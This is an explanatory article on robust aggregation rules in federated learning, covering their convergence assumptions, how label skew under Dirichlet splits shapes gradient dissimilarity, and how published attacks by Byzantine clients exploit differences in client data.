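# Robust aggregation in federated learning when clients hold different data, and the smoothness assumptions behind its guarantees

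## Federated training with clients that may send anything

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting that data in one place. Each party, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, is called a client. Clients train on their own records and send only the results to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. In *ByzFL*, a paper on a software library for testing such systems, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) point to health care and finance as natural uses, because law and ethics often keep institutions in those fields from pooling sensitive records.

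The server receives each client's update but cannot see the data or computation behind it. A client with failing hardware, corrupted files or a hostile owner can therefore send numbers unrelated to training. If the server averages everything it receives, one such client can ruin the model. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that tolerates some bad inputs, and several of these rules come with proofs that training still succeeds. The main assumptions in these proofs are that honest clients hold similar data and that the function that training minimises has bounded curvature.

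### One training round

A model has $d$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector $\theta$. For client $i$, the loss function $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ measures the average error that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on that client's data. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of this function, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, over and over. With $n$ clients, round $t$ goes like this:

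1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ to all clients.
2. Each client computes its gradient $g_i = \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_{t-1})$ and sends it back.
3. The server turns the $n$ vectors into one with an aggregation rule $F$, so that $R_t = F(g_1,\dots,g_n)$.
4. The server takes a step of size $\gamma$: $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma R_t$.

In ordinary federated learning, $F$ averages the clients' vectors. Practical systems vary the other steps. Clients usually compute the gradient on a mini-batch, a small random sample of their data, which gives a noisy estimate. To reduce the noise, they may send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. In federated averaging, a widely used scheme, each client takes several local training steps and returns its new parameters instead of a gradient. In every variant, the server must combine $n$ vectors into one.

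### Honest and Byzantine clients

An honest client follows this procedure, while a Byzantine client may send any vector. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assumed that Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and what every honest client is sending, and that they coordinate. A defence that works under these assumptions also protects against clients that send bad vectors by accident.

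The number of Byzantine clients is $f$. The server may know $f$, or an upper bound on it, but not which clients are Byzantine. The proofs also require the same clients to stay Byzantine throughout training. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed that if a different group could be Byzantine in each round, no algorithm would converge to the right answer.

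Since nobody can say what data a Byzantine client holds, training aims only at the honest loss, the average over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of honest clients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \mathcal{L}_i(\theta).$$

If the server takes a plain average, a single client can set the result to any value. Suppose the model has one parameter and two honest clients send 2 and 4, which average 3. A third client can move the average to −100 by sending −306, since (2 + 4 − 306)/3 = −100. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server computes any weighted sum of the inputs with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client can make the result equal any vector it chooses.

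Bad values can do damage without being large. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues split handwritten digits at random over 40 machines and corrupted two of the machines (5%). Those two computed their gradients correctly, but on wrong labels (a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8). With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. With a median instead, it was 87.2%. That recovery depended on the random split. In 2025, González and colleagues tested a trimmed mean on ten honest clients with very different data and two Byzantine ones. It performed well under one of three attacks but did worse under the other two, even with two extra protective steps applied first.

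### Five aggregation rules

Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the vectors that reach the server and $[x]_k$ for the $k$-th coordinate of a vector.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the received vectors, namely the one with the closest neighbours. For each $i$, let $N_i$ be the $n-f-2$ other vectors nearest to $x_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = x_{i^*},\qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j\in N_i}\|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

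The score must count only near neighbours. If it summed the squared distances to all the vectors, two Byzantine clients could cooperate to defeat it. One would send an enormous vector, which drags the average of all inputs far away, and the other would send exactly that average. The server would pick the average because it always has the smallest sum of squared distances. The original proof requires $2f+2<n$. Discarding only the $f$ farthest vectors when computing a score extends the tolerance to every $f<n/2$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) both analyse a version of this kind.

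The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

$$[\mathrm{CM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_k = \mathrm{median}([x_1]_k,\dots,[x_n]_k).$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. If $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n$ are the values received for coordinate $k$, sorted by size, that coordinate of the result is

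$$\mathrm{TM}_k = \frac{s_{f+1}+s_{f+2}+\dots+s_{n-f}}{n-2f} .$$

Yin and colleagues gave the first sharp error rates for the median and the trimmed mean. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires $f$ or an upper bound on it.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_{v}\sum_{i=1}^n\|v-x_i\| .$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs. The distances are not squared, so a distant input pulls no harder than a near one. It treats each vector as a whole, so it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. For the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is the zero vector, while the geometric median is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Many papers call this rule RFA, for robust federated averaging or aggregation, after the algorithm Pillutla,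 Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) introduced in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. The geometric median has no closed formula, so they approximate it with a short series of weighted averages, which takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging. They apply it to the clients' parameters after local training, not to gradients. Their threat model is slightly weaker than the Byzantine one, because corrupted clients may send any update but must follow the cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates from the server.

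Centered clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, starts from a guess $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate. It shortens every difference $x_i - v$ to a length of at most $\tau$ and then averages:

$$\mathrm{CC}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

Therefore, no client can shift the result by more than $\tau/n$. The server can repeat the step from the new point, but one step is usually enough in practice. However, the method requires choosing $\tau$, and the proof only covers cases where at most one tenth of clients are Byzantine.

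In an example for comparing the rules, four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 10, which average 4, and one Byzantine client sends 1000.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 203.2 |
| Krum, original version | 2 |
| Krum, discarding only the $f$ farthest | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3 |
| Trimmed mean with $f=1$ | 5 |
| Geometric median | 3 |
| Centered clipping with $v=3$, $\tau=5$ | 4.4 |

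If the Byzantine client sends a million instead, the plain average jumps to about 200,003 and every other entry stays the same. None of the rules returns exactly 4, because the server has no way to tell that 10 is honest and 1000 is not, and the resulting error differs from rule to rule. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ measures this error as the largest ratio between a rule's squared error and the variance of the honest inputs.

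### What a convergence proof promises

Ideally, training would find the parameters with the lowest honest loss. But the loss of a neural network is non-convex, meaning that its surface can have many valleys, ridges and flat spots, and finding the lowest point of such a function is NP-hard in general. The goal in proofs is therefore a stationary point, where the gradient of the honest loss is zero. This may be a local minimum, though not necessarily the lowest one, or a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The usual measure of success is how small $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2$ becomes.

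To show that it becomes small, the proofs need to know that a gradient measured at one point still means something a short distance away. This is what smoothness provides. A function is $L$-smooth if, for all $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')\| \le L\,\|\theta-\theta'\| .$$

With a single parameter, the loss is a curve, and the smoothness condition says that its slope changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the slope is 6 at the current parameter and $L=2$, the slope needs at least 3 units to reach zero, so the loss keeps falling for at least that distance downhill. A step size of $\gamma = 1/L$ moves the parameter by 6/2 = 3 units, exactly the distance over which the loss is guaranteed to fall. Some simple curves have no such $L$. The slope of $|\theta|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the slope of $\theta^4$ changes faster the further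 $\theta$ is from zero.

A typical guarantee bounds the squared gradient after $T$ rounds by the sum of a term that shrinks as $T$ grows and an error floor that may not shrink. In the theorem of Allouah and colleagues for full gradients, the shrinking term is proportional to $1/T$. The floor depends on the aggregation rule and on how much honest gradients differ from one another, and more training does not lower it. The bound holds whatever the Byzantine clients send, but it applies only to the honest clients' training loss and does not directly bound accuracy on new data.

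### The assumption of identical data

Early proofs limited the error floor by assuming that honest clients' data or gradients follow the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues required the honest gradients in each round to be independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient. Yin and colleagues assumed that every data point on every machine was drawn independently from a single distribution. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, made the same assumption for convex losses, and Pillutla and colleagues proved convergence only for clients with identical data distributions and a least-squares loss.

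Under this assumption, an outlier is suspicious because every honest client's vector estimates the same target and differs from it only through sampling noise. By Chebyshev's inequality, an honest vector lands ten or more standard deviations from the target with probability at most 1/100 in any round, whatever the noise distribution. Larger mini-batches make outliers easier to detect, since a batch a hundred times larger cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of ten. The server can then discard distant vectors and lose little.

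The guarantees improve with more data in the same way. For the trimmed mean, the bound of Yin and colleagues on the gradient is of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

when each client holds $m$ examples, up to factors that depend on the model's size and on logarithms. Four times the data per client roughly halves it. The guarantee for Krum is cruder. Training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise, multiplied by a factor that grows with $n$ and $f$. For 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, the factor is about 11, so the proof stops helping once the true gradient is shorter than about eleven standard deviations of a single client's estimate. Larger mini-batches shrink that region too.

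Real clients rarely draw their data from the same distribution. A hospital that treats mostly children has a different loss function from one that treats mostly the elderly, so their gradients differ however many records each averages over. Label skew, where some classes are common at one client and rare at another, has the same effect. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that the server cannot distinguish an attack, which it should ignore, from an update that is the only source of information about unusual data.

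## How label skew makes honest gradients differ

In the convergence proofs, a single number stands for all the differences between honest clients. At given parameters $\theta$, take the squared distance from each honest client's gradient to the honest mean gradient, and average over the honest clients. The gradient dissimilarity $G^2$ is a ceiling on that average, and it has to hold at every $\theta$:

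$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2\le G^2 ,$$

where $g_i$ is client $i$'s gradient at $\theta$ and $\bar g$ is the honest mean gradient.

Suppose a model has one parameter and two honest clients have slopes of 2 and 4. The mean is 3, and the average squared distance from it is 1. If the slopes are −2 and 8, the mean is still 3, but the average squared distance is 25, and a Byzantine client can send anything between −2 and 8 without standing out. Allouah and colleagues base their guarantees on a bound on this average squared distance. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same quantity to measure robustness, with lower values being better.

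Experimenters set $G^2$ indirectly, by choosing how to split a dataset among simulated clients. They usually control the split with one number, the Dirichlet concentration $\alpha$. In the simplest kind of skew, clients differ only in how common each class is, and a short calculation gives the dissimilarity from $\alpha$.

### Splitting a dataset at random

Most experiments start from a standard image collection, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST or the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. In early studies, researchers sorted the images by class, cut the sorted list into shards and gave each client two. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, considered such splits somewhat unrealistic and wanted a way to vary clients continuously from identical to completely different.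 They built on the work of Yurochkin and colleagues, who had used a Dirichlet distribution with its parameter fixed at 0.5.

Each draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of random proportions that add up to one, such as 70% cats, 25% trucks and 5% frogs. The distribution has one positive parameter per entry, $a_1,\dots,a_c$, with sum $A$, and entry $k$ has mean $a_k/A$. When $A$ is large, draws lie close to the mean, and when it is small, most draws put nearly all their weight on one entry.

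Hsu and colleagues drew a list $q_i$ of class proportions for each client from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the class mix of the whole dataset. They simulated 100 clients with 500 CIFAR-10 images each and a uniform $p$. Each client's mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows, and a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

### Three meanings of α

Later papers often report only "Dirichlet with $\alpha=0.1$", which does not specify the split, because researchers use $\alpha$ to parameterize the distribution in three different ways.

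In Hsu and colleagues' version, the parameters are $\alpha p_k$ and add up to $\alpha$. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha=0.1$, each parameter is 0.01.

Other experimenters use the symmetric distribution $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$ for each client. With $\alpha=0.1$ and ten classes, every parameter is 0.1 and the sum is 1, so the clients are less skewed than under the convention of Hsu and colleagues at the same $\alpha$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the symmetric convention with 16 clients and 3,125 CIFAR-10 images for each. The paper also describes the clients as holding different amounts of data, which does not fit the equal allocation. When the classes are equally common, the $\alpha$ of Hsu and colleagues is the symmetric $\alpha$ times the number of classes, so with ten classes their $\alpha=1$ produces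 the same skew as a symmetric $\alpha=0.1$.

In the remaining convention, the experimenter draws, for each class, the share that goes to each client, so the Dirichlet distribution has one entry per client instead of one per class. The benchmark in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) splits data this way. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) gives the formula, in which the number of images a client receives from a class is its drawn share multiplied by the number of images in that class. Blades, a benchmark for robust federated learning, also works class by class, according to its *Source code for fedlib.datasets.partitioners.dirichlet_partitioner*.

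Drawing proportions separately for each class uses every image exactly once, but drawing them independently for each client does not. With 100 clients, 500 images per client and $\alpha$ close to zero, nearly all of a client's images come from one class. The number of clients assigned to a given class then averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, while the dataset holds enough images of that class for exactly 10 clients. The software must therefore reuse images from some classes or change the proportions.

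The price of the draw per class is that clients end up with different amounts of data. For $n$ clients and $c$ equally large classes, the standard deviation of a client's dataset size, relative to the average size, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{c\,(n\alpha+1)}} .$$

With 50 clients, ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, this comes to 0.90, so the typical deviation in dataset size is almost as large as the average. When $n\alpha$ is large, the class proportions at each client look much like symmetric draws, but with few clients they do not. With ten clients and $\alpha$ close to zero, each class goes entirely to one random client, so any given client has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of receiving no data. If class proportions were drawn separately for each client instead, that client would have data from one class.

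Flower, a general federated-learning framework, offers both approaches. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr_datasets.partitioner.dirichlet_partitioner* (2024) draws per class and can also even out the clients' dataset sizes. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr_datasets.partitioner.inner_dirichlet_partitioner* (2024) draws per client and turns a single $\alpha$ into a symmetric distribution.

Two of the main sources on robust aggregation leave their Dirichlet convention unclear. Allouah and colleagues sample with "a Dirichlet distribution of parameter $\alpha$" and call $\alpha=0.1$ extreme, 1 moderate and 10 low heterogeneity, but they do not give the parameter vector. In the ByzFL library paper, González and colleagues credit their Dirichlet split to Hsu and colleagues and give an example that divides MNIST among five honest clients with the parameter set to 0.5, but they do not write out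 the draw either. The citation does not settle which convention they used, because they may have borrowed the idea and not the exact formula.

### From class proportions to gradients

Suppose that a picture of a cat looks the same, statistically, at every client, and only the share of cats differs. Let $\mu_k(\theta)$ be the average gradient over all examples of class $k$. A client's gradient is then a weighted sum of these class gradients, with the client's class proportions as weights:

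$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{c} q_{ik}\,\mu_k(\theta).$$

Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, prove this for expected gradients. They conclude that, because the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the expected honest gradients must lie inside the shape whose corners are the class gradients. This shape is a triangle for three classes and a nine-dimensional analogue of a triangle for ten, however many parameters the model has. On MNIST, they found the variance of honest gradients concentrated in the nine main directions, consistent with the formula.

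The final layer of a classifier computes one score per class, and each score includes an adjustable offset. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the offset of class $k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, minus one if the example belongs to that class. An untrained model for ten digits gives each digit a probability of about 10%, so on a picture of a 3 the slope is about −0.9 for the offset of 3 and +0.1 for the other nine. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of 3 and lowers the others. A client that holds only 3s sends a gradient that pushes the model this way in every round, while a client that holds only 8s sends one that raises the score of 8 and lowers the others.

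The size of the differences follows from the covariance of the Dirichlet distribution, a textbook formula. If $p_k=a_k/A$ is the average proportion of class $k$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q_{ik},q_{il})=\frac{p_k\,\mathbf{1}[k=l]-p_k p_l}{A+1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=l]$ is 1 if $k$ and $l$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Let $\bar\mu=\sum_k p_k\mu_k$ be the gradient for the average class mix. A client's deviation from it is $\sum_k (q_{ik}-p_k)\mu_k$. Squaring the length of this vector, taking the expectation and inserting the covariance gives

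$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i-\bar\mu\|^2=\sum_{k,l}\mathrm{Cov}(q_{ik},q_{il})\,\langle\mu_k,\mu_l\rangle=\frac{\sum_k p_k\|\mu_k\|^2-\|\bar\mu\|^2}{A+1}=\frac{V(\theta)}{A+1}.$$

The numerator $V(\theta)=\sum_k p_k\|\mu_k-\bar\mu\|^2$ is the between-class variance of the gradients. It depends on the model and the task. The denominator depends only on the split. For ten equal classes, $A$ is $10\alpha$ in the symmetric convention and $\alpha$ in that of Hsu and colleagues, which gives these values of $1/(A+1)$:

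| $\alpha$ | Symmetric $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$ | $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |

For the offsets of the untrained digit classifier, each of the ten class gradients has squared length $0.9^2+9\times 0.1^2=0.9$ and their average is zero, so $V=0.9$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the expected squared deviation is 0.45 in the symmetric convention and 0.82 in the other.

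The choice of convention can change how much the settings in an experiment differ in dissimilarity. If Allouah and colleagues used symmetric draws, their moderate setting has less than a fifth of the dissimilarity of their extreme one. If they used $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, it has more than half. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) tests CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.05$, 0.075, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. With symmetric draws, the factor halves from 0.67 at $\alpha=0.05$ to 0.33 at $\alpha=0.2$. With $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, it drops from 0.95 to 0.83, so the four settings from 0.05 to 0.2 would have nearly the same dissimilarity.

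The same arithmetic also applies to splits that don't use a Dirichlet distribution. If each client holds equal amounts of $s$ classes, picked at random from ten, the factor is $(10-s)/(9s)$. For two classes per client it is 0.44, slightly less than for a symmetric $\alpha$ of 0.1. For one class per client it is 1, the largest value possible when classes are equally common. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping* includes a split of this kind for MNIST, made by sorting the images by digit and cutting the list into equal pieces, one per honest client. With ten honest clients, each would hold essentially one digit.

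An inequality has to replace the exact formula when the skew follows no particular distribution. *FedCal* (2024), a paper about whether a federated model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, assumes that each client's class mix stays within a fixed discrepancy of the global mix, and uses Pinsker's inequality to bound gradient dissimilarity. The inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions to $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If no class gradient is longer than $M$, a client's gradient lies within $M\sqrt{2D}$ of the global one. This bound can be loose: for a client that holds one of ten equal classes, $D=\ln 10\approx 2.3$, and in the offset example the bound on the squared distance is about 4.1, while the true value is 0.9.

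### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average over many random splits, but a real experiment uses a handful. The formula also measures deviations from the average class mix, while the definition of $G^2$ measures them from the mean of the honest clients in the experiment. With independent draws, this difference multiplies the expected value by $1-1/(n-f)$, which is an 8% reduction for the 13 honest clients in one of Allouah and colleagues' MNIST tests. Random variation between splits matters more, because 13 random class mixes can easily be more or less alike than usual.

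Clients can also differ in what a class looks like. Two hospitals may see pneumonia equally often but use different X-ray machines, so the class gradients vary from client to client. If each client's gradient carries an extra shift that is independent of its class mix and averages to zero, the average squared length of that shift is added to $V/(A+1)$, and no value of $\alpha$ removes it. Bao and He point out that the weighted-sum formula still holds if clients mix a few shared data sources in different proportions, with sources in place of classes. Three types of X-ray machine would then be treated like three classes. The formula does not cover a shift that is unique to each client.

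Small datasets also make gradients differ by chance, because two clients with identical class mixes still hold different cat pictures. If $W$ is the average variance of single-example gradients within a class, this adds about $W/m$ to the deviation of a client with $m$ examples. This hardly matters when skew is strong. At a symmetric $\alpha$ of 10, however, skew contributes only $V/101$, and chance contributes $W/500$ for a client with 500 images. The two are equal when $W$ is about five times $V$.

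The draw per class also gives clients datasets of different sizes. The honest loss counts every client equally, so a client with 100 images has as much influence as one with 5,000, and the mean of the honest gradients is no longer the gradient for the pooled data. Small clients also have larger chance deviations because their $m$ is small.

The most important simplification concerns $V(\theta)$, which changes throughout training while $\alpha$ stays fixed. In the offset example, suppose the model has learned to give 90% to the correct digit and to spread the remaining 10% evenly over the others. The slopes for a picture of a 3 are now −0.1 for the offset of 3 and about +0.011 for the rest. $V$ has fallen from 0.9 to 0.011, a factor of 81, although the clients' data are as skewed as before. $G^2$ has to hold at every $\theta$, so it reflects the worst point and can greatly overstate the differences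 at the end of a successful run. For some losses no finite $G^2$ exists. If one client's loss is $\theta^2/2$ and another's is $3\theta^2/2$, the dissimilarity is $\theta^2$, which has no upper limit. The looser $(G,B)$-dissimilarity covers such cases because it lets the bound grow with the honest gradient.

In federated averaging, clients send the result of many local steps, so dissimilarity between gradients at one point describes their updates only roughly. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *WHERE to Generate Matters*, measured the updates themselves on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$. Half of the clients took part in each round, each training for ten passes over its data. The researchers scaled every client's parameter change to length one and computed the weighted variance. The variance is 0 if all clients move in the same direction and 1 if their directions cancel out. It ignores the length of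 the updates, so it is not an estimate of $G^2$. Lee and colleagues conclude, in line with earlier reports, that gradient dissimilarity predicts the practical performance of federated averaging only loosely.

The same label skew can lead to very different accuracy, depending on how the server updates the model. In the 2019 experiments, all clients were honest and 5 of the 100 reported in each round. As the skew increased, plain federated averaging fell to around 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for ordinary training on pooled data. When the server added momentum to its own steps, accuracy stayed above 75% on the same range of splits, a difference of some 40 points at the highest skew.

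### Noise within a client and difference between clients

An honest vector can miss the honest mean for two unrelated reasons. The client may have computed its gradient on an unrepresentative mini-batch, or its whole dataset may be unlike the others'. Bao and He call the first part the inner deviation and the second the outer deviation. The proofs have a separate constant for each. $G^2$ limits the difference between clients, and $\sigma^2$ limits the noise within one. In the version of Allouah and colleagues, $\sigma^2$ is a bound, for every honest client and every $\theta$, on the average squared distance between the gradient of a single example and the gradient over that client's whole dataset:

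$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\|\nabla\ell(\theta,z)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\|^2\le\sigma^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the client's dataset of $m$ examples and $\ell(\theta,z)$ is the loss on example $z$.

Under pure label skew, single-example gradients across all clients have a total variance of $W+V$, however the examples are divided among clients. The split affects only how the between-class part $V$ is shared between differences among clients and noise within them. On average, $1/(A+1)$ of $V$ becomes difference between clients, and the remaining $A/(A+1)$ stays within them as noise. With ten classes and a symmetric $\alpha$ of 10, 99% of $V$ is noise within clients. At an $\alpha$ of 0.1, half of it is. With one class per client, all of $V$ lies between clients, and each client's gradients are less noisy because its examples all share a class.

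Larger batches reduce the noise in each client's gradient but not the difference between clients. The gradient of a mini-batch of $b$ examples, drawn at random from a client's data, has $1/b$ of the single-example variance. In the offset example at a symmetric $\alpha$ of 0.1, the difference between clients and the single-example noise within them are both 0.45 on average. The noise falls to 0.018 with 25 examples per batch and to 0.0045 with 100, while the difference between clients stays at 0.45. It would still be 0.45 if every honest client used its entire dataset and the noise were zero.

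Client momentum has a similar effect without extra computation in each round. If $g_t^{(i)}$ is client $i$'s latest gradient, its running average is

$$m_t^{(i)}=\beta\,m_{t-1}^{(i)}+(1-\beta)\,g_t^{(i)},$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A gradient from $s$ rounds ago has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^s$ in this average. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance shrinks by the sum of the squared weights, which is $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$. For $\beta=0.9$ that is 1/19, and for $\beta=0.99$ it is 1/199. The difference between clients comes back in every round with the same sign, so its weights simply add up, and their sum is one.

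Allouah and colleagues prove a bound of this form. The expected average squared distance between the honest clients' momentum vectors and their mean is at most

$$3\left[\frac{(1-\beta)(n-f+1)}{(1+\beta)(n-f)}\,\sigma^2+G^2\right].$$

The factor of 3 comes from how the proof splits the distance into parts, and does not mean that momentum triples the difference between clients. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the first term vanishes but the second does not change. A large $\beta$ also makes the running average lag behind the true gradient, because the average includes gradients computed at old parameters. The proof needs smoothness and small steps to control this lag.

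Allouah and colleagues used batches of 25 and $\beta=0.9$ in their MNIST experiments. Once the running average has settled, the noise is as low as it would be with a batch of $25\times 19=475$ examples. In the offset example, if half of the between-class variance is between clients and half is within them, the variance between honest clients is then about 475 times the variance of their noise.

The server momentum in the 2019 experiments works on a different quantity. Five clients reported in each round of those experiments, and the average of five skewed clients differs by chance from the average of all 100, in a new direction each round. Server momentum averages over rounds and therefore over more clients, which probably explains much of the gain. In the setting of Allouah and colleagues, every client reports in every round, so the honest clients' average has no such sampling error for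 the server to remove.

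## How rules built for identical clients fail

Larger batches and momentum reduce the noise in honest gradients but not the differences between clients. Krum, the medians and most other early rules rely on honest vectors lying close together, so any vector from the middle of the group is a good estimate of the honest mean. When clients hold different data, the middle of the group can be far from the mean, and the rules can fail even if every client is honest.

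### Failure without an attacker

In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate this failure with clients that each hold one number, either +1 or −1. With 21 honest clients, ten holding +1 and eleven holding −1, the mean is −1/21, or about −0.05. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median both return −1, because for single numbers both equal the ordinary median. Krum also returns −1. With $f=0$, it scores each client by summing the squared distances to its 19 nearest neighbours, and returns the value with the lowest score. A client with −1 has ten neighbours at distance zero and nine at a squared distance of 4, so it scores 36, while a client with +1 scores 40. If one client switched from −1 to +1, the mean would move by less than 0.1, but all three rules would jump from −1 to +1.

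Suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter $\theta$ and the client's number $x_i$, so that its gradient is $\theta-x_i$. The median gradient is then $\theta+1$, and training stops at $\theta=-1$, where the honest loss is 0.95, compared with 0.50 at the mean. The ten clients with +1 have no influence on where training ends. Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar failure on identical data when clients computed each gradient from a single example, and larger batches fixed it. Larger batches would not help here, because the clients' numbers contain no noise.

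The same paper includes a test on MNIST without attackers. Each digit was about half as common as the one before, so the most common was 500 times as frequent as the rarest. The researchers sorted the images by digit and cut the list into equal pieces, one per client. (The number of clients is 20 in the text but 24 in the table of settings.) About half of the clients therefore held only the most common digit. The test images had the same imbalance, so a model that recognises only the three most common digits would be about 87% accurate.

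When clients held different mixes of digits, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and centered clipping 98.78%, while Krum reached 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. The last three rules all exceeded 97% when every client had the same mix. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that, with different mixes, these three rules had learned only the top two or three digits. Centered clipping, with a radius of 10, probably left most honest gradients unchanged, which would make it almost the same as averaging.

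### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack, from the same paper, all Byzantine clients copy the vector of one honest client. The server cannot tell the copies from the original, so a filter that rejected them would reject the original too. To do the most damage, the attackers use about one pass over the data to find the direction in which honest vectors differ most, then copy a client whose vector lies far out in that direction.

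Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, on a dataset in which all digits were equally common. In the skewed version, they sorted the images so that each honest client held images of roughly one digit. Training lasted only 600 steps, so even the best accuracies are lower than in the test without attackers.

| Rule | Same mix of digits at every client | Images sorted by digit |
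|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centered clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Plain averaging has no defence at all, yet it wins. Let $x_*$ be the copied vector and $\bar x$ the honest mean. With $f$ copies among $n$ clients, the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}x_i+f\,x_*\Big)=\bar x+\frac{f}{n}\,(x_*-\bar x).$$

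When 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine and all copy one honest client's update $x_*$, they pull the average one fifth of the way from the honest mean $\bar x$ to $x_*$. The average's squared error is therefore 1/25 of the squared distance between $\bar x$ and $x_*$. Krum tends to return $x_*$, because the copied client has five neighbours at distance zero, and Krum's squared error is then the full squared distance.

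Medians fail in a similar way, one parameter at a time. Suppose each of the 20 honest clients holds a random +1 or −1 for every parameter, and five Byzantine clients all copy one honest client. The expected squared error per parameter is about 0.04 for the average, 0.83 for the coordinate-wise median and 0.95 for Krum in a large model. In simulations of this kind, Karimireddy and colleagues found that the geometric median did slightly better than the other two but worse than averaging.

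Averaging succeeds here only because the Byzantine clients send a vector of ordinary size, not an enormous one.

### Attacks inside the honest spread

Byzantine clients can also do harm with vectors that lie within the normal range of honest ones. In the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), they estimate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the honest values for each parameter $k$. They then all send $\mu_k-z\sigma_k$, with the same $z$ for all parameters. They choose $z$ large enough to do damage but small enough that some honest clients lie even further out. With 50 clients, 24 of them Byzantine, the attackers need two honest clients beyond their own value to form a majority. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, about 4% of them lie below $\mu_k-1.75\sigma_k$, so with $z=1.75$ the median lands at or near the Byzantine value.

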